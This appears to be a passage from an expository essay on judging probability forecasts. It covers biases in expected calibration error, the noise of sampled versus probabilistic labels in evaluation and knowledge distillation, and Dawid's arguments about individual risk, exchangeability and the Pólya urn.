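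He also writes that ECE recovers the correct ranking at *k* = 50, where nearly all the posteriors are close to 0 or 1. But in his results at that setting, the overconfident model still has the lower ECE, 0.0013 against 0.0041 for the posterior-matching model. For large *k*, the formula gives values close to ln 2/(9*k*) for the overconfident model and ln 2/(3*k*) for the posterior-matching model, so the posterior-matching model's ECE stays about three times as large however informative the scans become.

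Leznik lists the threshold among the paper's limitations and calls it the simplest illustration, but wrongly maintains that his argument holds whenever the outcome is a draw from the posterior. His warning is sound for anyone who makes test labels by rounding probabilities.

### A forecast of 51%

Leznik's other argument does use drawn outcomes. If the posterior is 0.51, a forecast of 51% misses by about half whatever happens, while a forecast of 99% misses badly only 49% of the time. He therefore expects ECE to favour the overconfident forecast.

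The arithmetic is right for a single case. The expected absolute error of the 51% forecast is 0.51 × 0.49 + 0.49 × 0.51 = 0.4998. For 99% it is 0.51 × 0.01 + 0.49 × 0.99 = 0.4902, which is slightly better, and a forecast of 100% would do better still. In general, the expected absolute error is

$$p(1-q)+(1-p)q=p+(1-2p)\,q,$$

a straight line in *q*. When *p* is above one half, the line slopes downwards all the way to *q* = 1. Absolute error therefore rewards rounding, and Lai and colleagues give it as an example of a score that isn't proper. *Properization* (2018), a paper on turning improper scores into proper ones, traces it to work by Dawid in 1986. Squared error doesn't have this defect, since the expected scores are 0.250 for the 51% forecast and 0.480 for the 99% forecast.

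However, ECE averages the outcomes in each bin before taking the absolute value, so it differs greatly from the average absolute error of individual forecasts once a bin contains more than one case. The table gives the expected ECE when every case has a posterior of 0.51 and a forecaster gives the same probability each time.

| Cases in the bin | Forecast of 51% | Forecast of 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.490 |
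| 2 | 0.255 | 0.485 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.480 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.480 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.480 |

The overconfident forecast scores better only when it is alone in its bin. In a simulation like Leznik's, with *k* = 2 and 5,000 cases, the posterior-matching model's smallest bin would still hold about 170 cases.

### Why ECE runs high in small samples

Every entry in the column for the 51% forecast should be zero, so the nonzero entries show a weakness of ECE. With 100 cases and a probability of 0.5, the observed frequency has a standard error of 0.05. The average size of a normally distributed error is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard error, so a perfect forecaster's expected ECE is about 0.04.

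Taking the absolute value of estimated gaps makes the negative ones positive, which Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026) call folding in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*. Folding inflates the average gap most when the true gap is small compared with its standard error. In one of their illustrations, a true gap of 0.010 appears as 0.025 on average, while a true gap of 0.045 appears as 0.047.

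Measured calibration error tends to be higher in smaller samples, even when the model is the same. GUSTO-I was a trial with 40,830 heart attack patients, of whom 7.0% died within 30 days. A model was fitted to 8,830 of them and tested on samples of the rest, using a measure similar to expected calibration error (ECE) but with a smooth curve instead of bins. The average error was 0.0130 in samples of 500 patients and 0.0044 in the full 32,000. A perfectly calibrated model would have scored about 0.0120 in the smaller samples. This bias also matters for fairness audits, because a model that is equally well calibrated for two groups will tend to look worse for the smaller one.

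Folding can also reverse a ranking. With Leznik's posteriors at *k* = 2 and drawn outcomes, a model that uses the scans and outputs the posterior has a true calibration error of 0, and a forecaster who always says 52% has an error of 0.02. But with 500 cases, the expected ECE is about 0.032 for the model and 0.025 for the forecaster, because the model's forecasts are spread over ten bins and pick up noise in each, while the forecaster's all fall in one. With 10,000 cases, the expected ECEs are about 0.007 and 0.020, and the ranking is correct.

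An evaluator who scores forecasters by ECE in a small sample can favour the wrong one on average, even when the outcomes are drawn from the right probabilities. The Brier score doesn't have this problem, because its expected value is 0.083 for the right forecaster and 0.250 for the wrong one at any sample size. This supports Ferrer and Ramos's advice to choose between forecasters by proper scores.

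### Corrections for the bias

The bias is easy to remove if the evaluator squares the gaps instead of taking absolute values. The expected square of an observed gap is the square of the true gap plus the variance of the observed frequency, and the evaluator can estimate that variance and subtract it:

$$(\bar q_b-\bar y_b)^2-\frac{\bar y_b(1-\bar y_b)}{n_b-1}.$$

For the imaginary radiologist who says 70% for all 114 findings in subcategory 4C, the squared gap is 0.0052 and the correction is 0.0016. Subtracting the correction leaves 0.0036, which reduces the estimated gap from 7.2 percentage points to 6.0. Kumar, Liang and Ma recommended this correction to machine-learning researchers in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), and *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) notes that meteorologists had published it in 2012. Lai and colleagues subtract the same kind of variance estimate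 from the Brier score to estimate how far forecasts are from the true probabilities. Their method assumes that all the cases in a group share one probability.

Absolute gaps are harder to correct. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a method that simulates new outcomes from the observed frequencies, measures how much the simulated noise raises ECE, and subtracts that amount. The result can be slightly negative. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) proposes a different method, which assumes that higher forecasts go with higher frequencies. The paper found that this method's average bias was about a third smaller than that of a debiased estimate.

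Sadatsafavi and colleagues favour a method that shrinks the whole error curve by a factor chosen so that adding noise would bring the curve back to its observed average size. In the GUSTO-I samples of 500 patients, this reduced the estimated average error from 0.0130 to 0.0067. The estimate from all 32,000 patients was 0.0039, so some of the bias remained.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) proves that no estimate of calibration error can be unbiased, even in the simplest setting, and proposes an estimator that errs on the low side. It uses part of the data to decide whether forecasts of each size are too high or too low, then averages how far the outcomes in the remaining cases fall on the predicted side of the forecasts. Noise in those outcomes can cancel because they played no part in choosing the side. In tests on 176 real classifiers with outcomes redrawn from known probabilities,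 most of the estimators that used the same outcomes for both steps came out too high in 69% to 98% of the trials, while the versions of the new method did so in 13% to 34%.

Wide bins cause an error in the opposite direction. If a model is 10 points too high on half the cases in a bin and 10 points too low on the other half, the bin shows no gap. Kumar and colleagues prove that binning can only understate the true calibration error. For one image classifier, the estimated error was about 0.02 with the 15 bins researchers commonly used, but finer bins showed that the error was at least twice as high.

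### Which labels mislead

A simple test separates labels that mislead from labels that only add noise. Let *Z* be any label, hard or soft, and let *m*(*x*) be its average among cases with information *x*. The derivation at the start of this section works just as well with *Z* in place of *Y* and *m* in place of *p\**:

$$E\bigl[(q-Z)^2\bigr]=E\bigl[(q-m)^2\bigr]+E\bigl[(Z-m)^2\bigr].$$

The Brier score therefore favours forecasts close to *m*, whatever *m* is. ECE and SMECE compare the average forecast in each bin with the average of *m* there. If *m* equals *p\**, the label only adds noise. Otherwise, the best-scoring forecast is wrong, and a larger sample won't correct it. The table applies this to growths with a 70% probability of malignancy.

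| Label | Average label | Variance of the label | Forecast with the best expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct posterior | 0.70 | 0 | 70% |
| Biopsy result | 0.70 | 0.21 | 70% |
| Average of three independent draws | 0.70 | 0.07 | 70% |
| Posterior rounded to 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Majority result of three independent draws | 0.784 | 0.17 | 78.4% |
| Result of a biopsy that misses a tenth of cancers | 0.63 | 0.23 | 63% |
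| Output of an overconfident teacher model | 0.90 | 0 | 90% |

Noise and bias are separate properties. The rounded posterior and the teacher's output both mislead even though they have no noise, while an accurate biopsy is very noisy but doesn't mislead. The effect of using three draws depends on how an evaluator combines them. Their average is a better label than a single draw, but their majority result favours overconfidence. With more draws, the average gets closer to 0.70 and the majority result gets closer to 1.

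Soft labels are therefore not necessarily safer than outcomes. If a posterior used as a label was computed from the wrong prior, an evaluator can discover the error by comparing the posterior with accurate biopsies, but not by scoring forecasts against it.

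## What a known probability saves

When forecasts are judged against biopsy results, the right forecaster scores better on average, but an evaluator may need hundreds of results before that forecaster is reliably ahead. An evaluator who knew *p\** could reach the same conclusion with far fewer cases, and we can calculate how many fewer.

### Removing the noise of the draw

Let *S* be the score of a forecast. It varies because patients differ in *x*, and also because patients with the same *x* can have different outcomes. The law of total variance separates these two sources:

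$$\mathrm{Var}(S)=\mathrm{Var}\bigl(E[S\mid X]\bigr)+E\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(S\mid X)\bigr].$$

An evaluator who knows *p\** can replace each score with its expected value given *x*. This leaves the expected score unchanged and removes the last term of the variance.

For the Brier score, that term has a simple form. Since *Y* is 0 or 1, (*q* − *Y*)² equals *q*² + (1 − 2*q*)*Y*, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(S\mid X)=(1-2q)^2\,p^*(1-p^*).$$

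Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a 70% chance of cancer and half have a 92% chance, and the radiologist reports each patient's chance exactly. The variance of the Brier score for one patient is then 0.047, and about 90% of it comes from the randomness of the outcome given that patient's chance. The rest comes from the mix of patients, and knowing *p\** doesn't remove it.

### 70% against 60%

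Suppose every event in a contest has a probability of 0.7. One forecaster always says 70% and another always says 60%. When the event occurs, the 60% forecast has the worse Brier score, by 0.07. When it doesn't, the 60% forecast has the better score, by 0.13. The average gap is

$$0.7(0.07)-0.3(0.13)=0.01$$

in favour of the 70% forecaster, with a standard deviation of 0.20 × √0.21, or about 0.092. The noise in a single event is therefore nine times as large as the difference the evaluator wants to detect.

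After 100 independent events, the 70% forecaster's expected lead is 1.0 points, with a standard deviation of 0.92. By the normal approximation, the worse forecaster is ahead about 14% of the time. (The exact figures are 12% ahead and 5% tied, because the two scores are equal when exactly 65 of the events occur.)

An evaluator might want an 80% chance of detecting the better forecaster, using a one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate. The number of events required is

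$$n=\left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\times 0.0917}{0.01}\right)^2\approx 520.$$

Log loss doesn't help, since it would take about 540.

If the evaluator knows that the probability is 0.7, one case is enough to compare the two forecasts. Their squared distances from 0.7 are 0 and 0.01, and the evaluator can calculate these without knowing the outcome. If the probabilities varied between cases, the evaluator would still need enough cases to represent the mix.

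The saving grows quickly as the forecasters get closer. The table keeps the probability at 0.7 and the better forecast at 70%.

| Worse forecast | Chance that it leads after 100 events | Events needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5% | 130 |
| 60% | 14% | 520 |
| 65% | 29% | 2,100 |
| 69% | 46% | 52,000 |

Each time the gap between the forecasts halves, the evaluator needs four times as many events.

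### Confidence intervals for distance from unknown probabilities

As the previous section showed, the difference between two Brier scores estimates which forecaster was closer to the unknown probabilities. To find out how uncertain that estimate is, Lai and colleagues start from the difference between two squared distances:

$$(q'-p)^2-(q-p)^2=q'^2-q^2-2p\,(q'-q).$$

The terms in *p*² have cancelled, so the unknown probability appears only in a linear term. Putting the outcome *Y* in place of *p* therefore gives the right answer on average. The error for each event is −2(*q′* − *q*)(*Y* − *p*), which has a variance of 4(*q′* − *q*)²*p*(1 − *p*). This is also unknown, but *p*(1 − *p*) is never more than ¼, so the variance is at most (*q′* − *q*)². With *n* events, a cautious 95% confidence interval is the observed difference in Brier scores plus or minus

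$$\frac{1.96}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (q'_i-q_i)^2}.$$

In the comparison of the 70% and 60% forecasts, suppose 70 of the first 100 events occur. The estimated difference is 0.010, with a margin of 0.020, so the evaluator can't tell which forecaster is closer. If 364 of 520 events occur, the estimate is still 0.010, but the margin falls to 0.009, which is small enough to tell.

Lai and colleagues estimated how much worse the rain forecasts in Queens became with each extra day of lead time, up to seven days. The estimates ranged from 0.007 to 0.021. The intervals excluded zero for the second, third, fourth and sixth days, but not for the fifth and seventh.

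The method assumes that each event has a probability given what came before it, and that forecasters state their numbers before the outcome. It doesn't assume that the events are independent or equally likely, so it doesn't require a model of the weather. The interval relies on a normal approximation and needs a reasonably large sample. The method doesn't work for some measures of distance, such as absolute distance, |*q* − *p*|, because outcomes can stand in for the probabilities only if the measure can be rewritten in a form that is linear in *p*.

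Estimating how far one forecaster is from the true probabilities is harder, because *p*² no longer cancels, so the adjusted Brier score in the previous section needed groups of cases with equal probabilities. Lai and colleagues have bank loans in mind, because international rules require banks to use at least seven risk groups for borrowers who haven't defaulted.

If a group actually mixes different probabilities, the adjustment subtracts too much. In the earlier example, all the patients were told 70%, although half had a 50% chance of cancer and half a 90% chance. Their expected Brier score and the estimated noise are both 0.21, so the forecaster looks perfect, even though the true mean squared distance is 0.04. In comparisons between two forecasters, the same mistake is less harmful because it only makes the confidence intervals wider than necessary.

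### Comparing a score with the forecaster's own expectation

A Brier score as good as 0.085 could come from easy questions. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, an article in the journal of the forecasting platform Metaculus, suggests comparing it with the score expected if the forecaster's probabilities are right. Someone who says *q* and believes it expects a Brier score of *q*(1 − *q*). To expect 0.085 on every question, a forecaster would have to say about 91% or 9% each time.

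The difference between the actual and the predicted score is

$$(q-Y)^2-q(1-q)=(1-2q)(Y-q),$$

and its expected value is (1 − 2*q*)(*p* − *q*). This is zero if the forecast is right, but also if the forecast is 50%. The table shows the expected results when the true probability is 0.7.

| Forecast | Brier score the forecaster expects | Brier score to expect at *p* = 0.7 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
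| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.22 | −0.02 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.22 | +0.06 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.27 | +0.22 |

If the true probability is 70%, forecasts of 60% and 80% get the same Brier score on average. The check can still distinguish them, because the underconfident forecaster scores better than expected and the overconfident one scores worse. In Metaculus Journal's simulations of 1,000 forecasts at a time, systematic over- or underconfidence mainly changed the predicted score, while random errors mainly made the actual score worse.

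In 1986, David Spiegelhalter turned this comparison into a formal test by dividing the total difference by the standard deviation it would have if the forecasts were right. The test can show that the 60% forecaster is wrong with about 140 events, compared with the 520 needed to show that 70% is better at the same power. It needs fewer events because it only has to distinguish a frequency of 70% from one of 60%, while comparing the two forecasters' scores requires distinguishing 70% from 65%, the frequency at which their scores would be equal.

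Passing the check shows very little about skill. Someone who says 50% every time always passes. The forecaster who gave all 419 breast findings a probability of 40.1% also passes, with actual and predicted scores of 0.240. Errors can also cancel. If two patients have chances of 70% and 90%, a forecaster who tells both 80% has an expected difference of zero between the actual and predicted scores. High values for both scores may mean that the questions were hard or that the forecaster knew nothing about them. The difference isn't a proper score, so a contest that rewarded small differences would reward saying 50%.

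Failing the check can also reveal little about how far off the forecasts were. Lai and colleagues object that perfect forecasts are an unrealistic standard, so almost any forecaster will fail given enough cases. Their confidence intervals are more useful than the check when there is a second forecaster to compare with.

### Training on probabilities

Known probabilities also reduce noise when a model is learning. A classifier learns by adjusting its parameters to lower its average loss on labelled examples. Suppose a patient has a 70% chance of cancer and the model says 70%. The log loss is 0.36 if the label is 1 and 1.20 if it is 0. If the label is the 70% probability itself, the loss is always 0.61, which is the average of the other two values weighted by how often they occur.

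In *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) used this fact to explain why a student model can benefit from a teacher's probabilities. They proved that a loss computed from the true class probabilities has the same expected value as one computed from sampled labels, and a lower variance unless every possible label gives the same loss. Zheng and Yang (2024) note in *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* that this follows directly from the law of total variance.

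Menon and colleagues tested the result on an artificial problem much like Leznik's clinic, but with ten measurements per case. They trained simple classifiers on between 5 and 500 examples, using either the exact probabilities or labels drawn from them. The classifiers trained on exact probabilities were noticeably more accurate when there were few examples, and the advantage shrank as the number of examples grew.

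In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024), Liu, Pan and colleagues made a similar comparison with reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people prefer. They took preference probabilities from a large existing reward model and used them to train two smaller ones, based on the language models Llama and Gemma. Some training runs used the probabilities themselves. Others used labels drawn from them on a scale with two, three or five levels, so that the average label equalled the probability. For example, a probability of 0.7 on the five-level scale became 0.8 two-thirds of the time and 0.5 otherwise. The table shows accuracy on a benchmark that differed from the training data.

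| Training label | Variance of the label at a probability of 0.7 | Accuracy, Llama | Accuracy, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probability itself | 0 | 81.9% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 0.02 | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 0.06 | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| 0 or 1 | 0.21 | 76.7% | 82.4% |

Most of the loss came from the last step, from three levels to two. On data like the training data, the differences were much smaller, at most half a percentage point between the probabilities and the 0-or-1 labels.

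### Faster learning or a better model

Sampled labels also make training less stable. In logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no events, each example moves the forecast in proportion to the label minus the forecast. If a model already forecasts 70% for a patient whose chance is 70%, that difference is 0.3 when the label is 1 and -0.7 when the label is 0. The resulting changes cancel on average, but the forecast keeps moving, whereas a label of 0.70 would leave it unchanged.

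Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026), in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, prove a general version of this for students that can represent the true probabilities. With a fixed step size, they show that the expected error of a student trained on exact probabilities shrinks to zero, while the standard guarantee for sampled labels leaves some error that doesn't shrink. Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, study students that see only some of the teacher's variables. With shrinking steps and parameters averaged over time, both kinds of training reach the same solution, but the student with a teacher gets close to it sooner, and its advantage grows with the variance of the labels.

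Xie and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained small versions of GPT-2, an early language model, with a larger version as the teacher. The models trained with a teacher needed fewer steps to reach a given loss, and the saving was largest on text whose next word was hard to predict. They conclude that distillation speeds up training but doesn't lead to a better final model. They cite a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues, which found that with enough data, a student with the best choice of teacher does no better than one trained directly on the labels.

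This seems to conflict with the gains in accuracy that Menon and Liu report because the teachers differ. In Xie and colleagues' version of the theory for a fixed dataset, the teacher learns from the same labels as the student. If seven of ten identical patients have cancer, a teacher fitted to those ten predicts 70%, and so does a student fitted to them directly. The teacher removes noise from the training steps but adds no information about *p\**. If the true probability is 60%, both are wrong by ten percentage points. A teacher that is given *p\**, or has learned from other patients, can correct the student.

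### When the teacher is wrong

A teacher's probabilities may be noisy, biased or both. Noise that averages to zero does limited harm. If a patient has a 70% chance of cancer, a sampled label is an unbiased estimate of 0.70 with a variance of 0.21. An unbiased teacher is therefore less noisy than the labels as long as its variance is below 0.21. Morad and colleagues show that with more classes, the break-even point also depends on the data and the student.

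A teacher's bias matters more as the number of labels grows. Suppose a teacher assigns a 60% probability to a group of patients whose true chance is 70%. A student that copies the teacher has a squared error of 0.01, while one that uses the average of *N* sampled labels has an expected squared error of 0.21/*N*. Copying the teacher therefore gives the lower expected error only when there are fewer than 21 labels.

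Menon and colleagues prove a bound with the same structure for the error in the student's estimate of its true expected loss. The bound is a variance term that shrinks as the number of examples grows, plus a term that depends on the teacher's distance from *p\** and doesn't shrink.

In practice, engineers often train on both kinds of label, adding the loss on the observed label to λ times the KL divergence from the teacher. For our group of patients, the forecast that minimizes this total is

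$$q=\frac{\bar y+\lambda\,p_T}{1+\lambda},$$

where *ȳ* is the fraction of patients with cancer and *p_T* is the teacher's probability. With 21 patients and λ = 1, the expected squared error is 0.005, half of what either source would give alone. But if λ stays at 1, the student approaches 65% as the data grow, and never reaches 70%. With 210 patients, the best λ is only 0.1.

*A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, interprets the teacher's probabilities as a Bayesian prior and λ as the strength of that prior. It recommends letting λ vary from case to case, so that the student relies on the teacher more where the teacher is trustworthy. This is sensible, but it requires knowing where the teacher is trustworthy, and the teacher's own confidence is a poor guide if the teacher is overconfident.

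The theory also explains why the most accurate teacher may not be the best one. Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability, so a teacher can be accurate and still give bad probabilities. Menon and colleagues trained image classifiers with between 8 and 56 layers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and used each as the teacher for an 8-layer student. The teachers' accuracy kept rising with depth, but their log loss got worse beyond 14 layers. The 14-layer teacher produced the most accurate student.

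Morad and colleagues tried to improve the teachers' probabilities with Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions from many plausible settings of a network's parameters. In 12 teacher-student pairings on CIFAR-100, students of Bayesian teachers were always more accurate than students of ordinary teachers, by 0.8 to 4.3 percentage points. In the pairing with the largest gain, the student's accuracy rose from 69.4% to 73.6%, although the Bayesian teacher was only 0.3 points more accurate than the ordinary one. In another pairing, the student's accuracy late in training fluctuated 30% less.

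They also converted ordinary teachers into Bayesian ones after training. All the converted teachers were less accurate than the originals, but their students did better in 11 of the 12 pairings.

Nobody knows the true class probabilities for the photographs in CIFAR-100, so these experiments can't show directly that the better teachers gave probabilities closer to the true ones. Menon and colleagues could check this in their artificial problem, where they knew the true probabilities. They made those probabilities more or less extreme without changing which class was more likely, so the teacher's accuracy stayed the same. The student was most accurate when the teacher gave the undistorted probabilities.

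## Whether there is one probability the forecaster should report

In a simulation, whoever sets up the problem decides what the forecaster gets to see, and that determines the right probability. In a clinic, two doctors may have different information about the same patient. Suppose half the patients have a 30% chance of cancer and half have a 70% chance, and a genetic marker separates the two groups. A doctor who hasn't tested for the marker should report 50% for every patient, while one who has should report 30% or 70%, depending on the result.

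Both doctors are calibrated. The table adds a third, who has seen the biopsy results.

| What the doctor knows | Forecasts | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the overall rate | 50% | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| The marker | 30% or 70% | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| The biopsy result | 0% or 100% | 0 | 0 |

The marker improves the Brier score by 0.04, the variance of the two risks around their average, but the first doctor hasn't made a mistake. That doctor is off by 20 percentage points for every patient when judged against the marker-based risks, and so is the second doctor when judged against 50%. Each target is right relative to an information base, Dawid's term for the body of evidence behind a forecast. He advises forecasters to use the more detailed evidence when they have it. When they don't, he sees no benefit in imagining the risks it would imply, because those risks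 depend on which unseen evidence they imagine.

If the first doctor hears that the second has said 70% for a patient, the first should say 70% too. Knowing only that someone has tested for the marker should not change the first doctor's forecast, since the average of 30% and 70% is still 50%.

Choosing which probability to report is harder after hearing from several experts. Suppose the starting probability of cancer is 50%, and one expert says 70% based on a scan while another says 70% based on a blood test. Each piece of evidence favours cancer by 7 to 3. If the two are independent among patients with cancer and among those without it, together they favour cancer by 49 to 9, so someone who hears both experts should report 84%, even though each expert said 70%.

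### Which group a patient belongs to

The marker divides patients into two groups, but real patients belong to many overlapping groups. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* gives the example of Alice, whose insurer wants to know the probability that she will die within a year. The insurer could look up the death rate among people of her age, sex and blood pressure, and could also match on her weight, job, marital status or vaccinations. Each set of traits may give a different rate. The insurer can't match on everything it knows about her, because too few people would be left to give a reliable rate.

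In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid traces this figure to the website of the genetics company Myriad, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. Jolie also wrote that the risk is different for each woman, but the figure described a group. Höltgen regards the doctors' method as a look-up table. The doctors chose to describe Jolie as a woman with the mutation and read off the rate. Other doctors might have used other categories.

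Dawid sees no good reason to believe that the rate would settle down to a limit, which he calls the "deep" risk, as the insurer or the doctor added more details. Evidence for such a limit would be hard to collect, because the matching group shrinks with each detail until only the patient is left. Even for a coin toss, someone who knew enough about the molecules of the thumb, the coin and the table might be able to predict the result perfectly.

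Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, distinguish individualized risk from individual risk, which people often confuse. Individualized risk is the rate in a group that shares a person's recorded characteristics, while individual risk is the person's own risk, which may differ from that of others in the group.

A misapplied formula led to a dispute over the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide. Of 116 offenders in the guide's fifth category, 35% committed another violent act. In 2007 Hart, Michie and Cooke gave a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 44% for the group. For an individual member, they applied a formula for the uncertainty in a group's rate to a group of one, which gave an interval of 3% to 91%. They concluded that the guide was almost useless for individuals.

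Their own illustration shows the problem. A player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond, so the probability of winning is 75%. For a single deal, the formula gives an interval of 12% to 99%, although nobody is uncertain about the 75%. Imrey and Dawid explain that an interval for individual risks requires data or assumptions about how much those risks vary within the group. The 35% rate provides neither, because it would be the same whether every member had a 35% risk or 35% were certain to reoffend and the rest were certain not to.

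### When a posterior matches a population rate

A Bayesian posterior still depends on the choice of group, through its prior. Suppose a test detects 90% of cancers and gives a false positive for 5% of people without cancer. If 2% of people at a screening clinic have cancer, then 200 of every 10,000 have it, and 180 of them test positive. Of the 9,800 without cancer, 490 test positive. So 180 of the 670 positive results are correct, and the posterior probability of cancer after a positive result is 27%.

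A physician at this clinic who believes that 20% of its patients have cancer will apply Bayes' rule to a positive result and get 82%. The arithmetic is right, but the answer is 55 percentage points too high. Over all patients, the physician's expected Brier score is 0.036, compared with 0.015 for someone who uses the correct prior. Someone who ignored the test and told everyone 2% would score 0.020, so a forecaster with a bad enough prior can do worse, even with an informative test and correct arithmetic, than one who knows the base rate and has no test.

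The physician's 82% would be right at a clinic for people with symptoms if 20% of those patients had cancer and the test had the same error rates. The table also includes a laboratory that receives equal numbers of samples from the two clinics and can't tell which clinic each came from.

| Where the sample is read | Share with cancer | Probability after a positive test | Probability after a negative test |
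|---|---|---|---|
| Screening clinic | 2% | 27% | 0.2% |
| Clinic for people with symptoms | 20% | 82% | 2.6% |
| Laboratory serving both | 11% | 69% | 1.3% |

The laboratory's 69% is a weighted average of the other two figures. It is closer to 82% than to 27% because more of the positive samples come from people with symptoms.

In each row, the posterior equals the population rate, the share of people with that result who have cancer. They are equal because the prior matches the mix of people who take the test, and because the model, here the two error rates, is correct. If the false positive rate at the screening clinic were actually 10%, only 16% of positive results would be correct, and a physician who used the right prior with the error rates assumed here would still report the wrong posterior.

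Changing how common each measurement is in a population does not by itself change the posterior *p\*(x)*. In his simulations, Leznik spread the measurements evenly instead of clustering them around two means, to include more uncertain cases. His formula still gives the right posterior for each measurement, provided that the outcomes follow it. The posterior does change if the disease becomes more or less common while still affecting the measurement in the same way.

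Leznik accepts either a posterior or a population rate as a target, and at the screening clinic the two are equal. But an evaluator still has to decide whether the target for a screening patient's sample is 27% or 69%, which depends on whether the forecaster knew which clinic sent it.

### How beliefs come to match frequencies

A person can have opinions about a coin without knowing its bias or thinking that the coin belongs to a population. Bruno de Finetti found a condition under which such opinions must come to match frequencies. The condition, called exchangeability, is that the probability the person gives a sequence of results doesn't depend on their order. For example, they must consider HHTTHTH as probable as HTHHTHT or any other sequence with four heads and three tails.

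De Finetti proved in 1937 that someone whose opinions about an endless series of tosses are exchangeable must be certain that the frequency of heads will approach some limit. They needn't know the limit, θ, but if they learned it, they would treat the tosses as independent, each with probability θ of heads. In symbols, their probability for any particular sequence of *n* tosses with *s* heads is

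$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\int_0^1 \theta^{\,s}(1-\theta)^{n-s}\,dF(\theta),$$

where *F* describes their opinion about θ. Their beliefs are therefore a mixture, just like the clinic's population. Someone who thinks that a coin is equally likely to have a 30% or a 70% bias towards heads gives the first toss a 50% chance of heads. But if it lands heads, they should give the second toss 58%, because the first result makes the 70% bias more likely.

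People who agree on exchangeability can start with very different opinions. Ann might consider every value of θ equally likely, while Bob strongly expects heads.

| Results so far | Ann's probability of heads next | Bob's probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 90% |
| 7 heads in 10 tosses | 67% | 80% |
| 700 heads in 1,000 tosses | 70.0% | 70.2% |

After 1,000 tosses, it hardly matters who was right at the start. This is the closest the theory comes to an objective probability based on opinions alone. But it doesn't help anyone judge the first forecast, and forecasting the result of a patient's biopsy is more like forecasting the first toss than the thousandth.

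Exchangeability is a weaker condition than the usual frequentist one, which requires the trials to be identical in every relevant respect. Dawid's example is a large group of students about to take an exam. You know that some are more able than others, but if you can't tell which, you may still treat their results as exchangeable. The whole group's failure rate would then be the right probability of failure for any one of them. If you learn that one student, Karl, is unusually bright, the group's failure rate is no longer right for him.

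### Karl's exam

Dawid then supposes the students take many exams, and asks for the risk that Karl will fail Statistics. You know that some exams are harder than others, but not which ones. You could use the rate at which Karl fails his other exams, since you have no reason to think Statistics differs from them. You could equally use the rate at which other students fail Statistics, since you have no reason to think Karl differs from them. Each rate is the right probability for someone who learns only that rate.

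Suppose Karl fails 10% of his other exams, 40% of the other students fail Statistics, and the failure rate over all students and exams is 20%. His risk of failing Statistics is 10% by the first method and 40% by the second. Someone with all the results could estimate both Karl's ability and the difficulty of Statistics. If each of these multiplies the odds of failure, a rough calculation gives 23%. Combining them differently would give a different number. Dawid notes that a general solution exists in principle, but it requires advanced mathematics and is hard to apply.

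If students can resit exams as often as they like, another candidate is the rate at which Karl would fail Statistics over endless attempts. This rate looks like the true risk because, if his attempts are exchangeable, it already takes everything else into account, and learning about other students or exams wouldn't change it.

### A limit made by its own draws

Dawid's next example undermines even this. Suppose each pass makes Karl more confident and more likely to pass again, while each failure has the opposite effect. An urn that starts with one red ball for a pass and one green ball for a failure can model this. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it, and adds another of the same colour, repeating this indefinitely.

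The draws affect one another, but they are exchangeable. The probability of red, red, green is

$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac23\times\tfrac14=\tfrac1{12},$$

and that of green, red, red is ½ × ⅓ × ½, which is also 1/12. By de Finetti's theorem, the proportion of red draws must therefore approach a limit. Before the first draw, every limit between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

Suppose the limit turns out to be 80%. The sensible probability of red on the first draw was still 50%, because the urn held one red ball and one green one. The draws produced the 80%, so it wasn't a hidden fact about the urn at that stage.

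The urn gives every sequence of colours exactly the same probability as Ann gives the corresponding sequence of heads and tails. After 75 successes in 100 trials, for example, both give the next success a probability of 76/102, or 74.5%. So nobody could tell from the record of a single series, however long, whether it came from a coin with a fixed but unknown bias or from an urn whose limit formed during the draws. They could see the difference only by starting again. The same coin would approach the same limit a second time, but an urn reset to one ball of each colour would probably approach a different one.

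This matters for evaluators who judge forecasts against a long-run frequency. A forecaster who said 50% on the coin's first toss didn't know its bias was 80%, whereas the urn forecaster knew everything there was to know. Dawid thinks the urn may be the better model of a criminal career, in which each new offence may make further ones more likely. An offender's lifetime rate would then be a poor standard for a forecast made before the first offence.

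### Checking posteriors by simulation

Even after deciding which posterior to aim at, a forecaster with a complicated model still has to calculate it. Statisticians often can't do this exactly, so they use algorithms that generate random draws from the posterior, and these algorithms can be wrong. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) studies a way to detect such errors.

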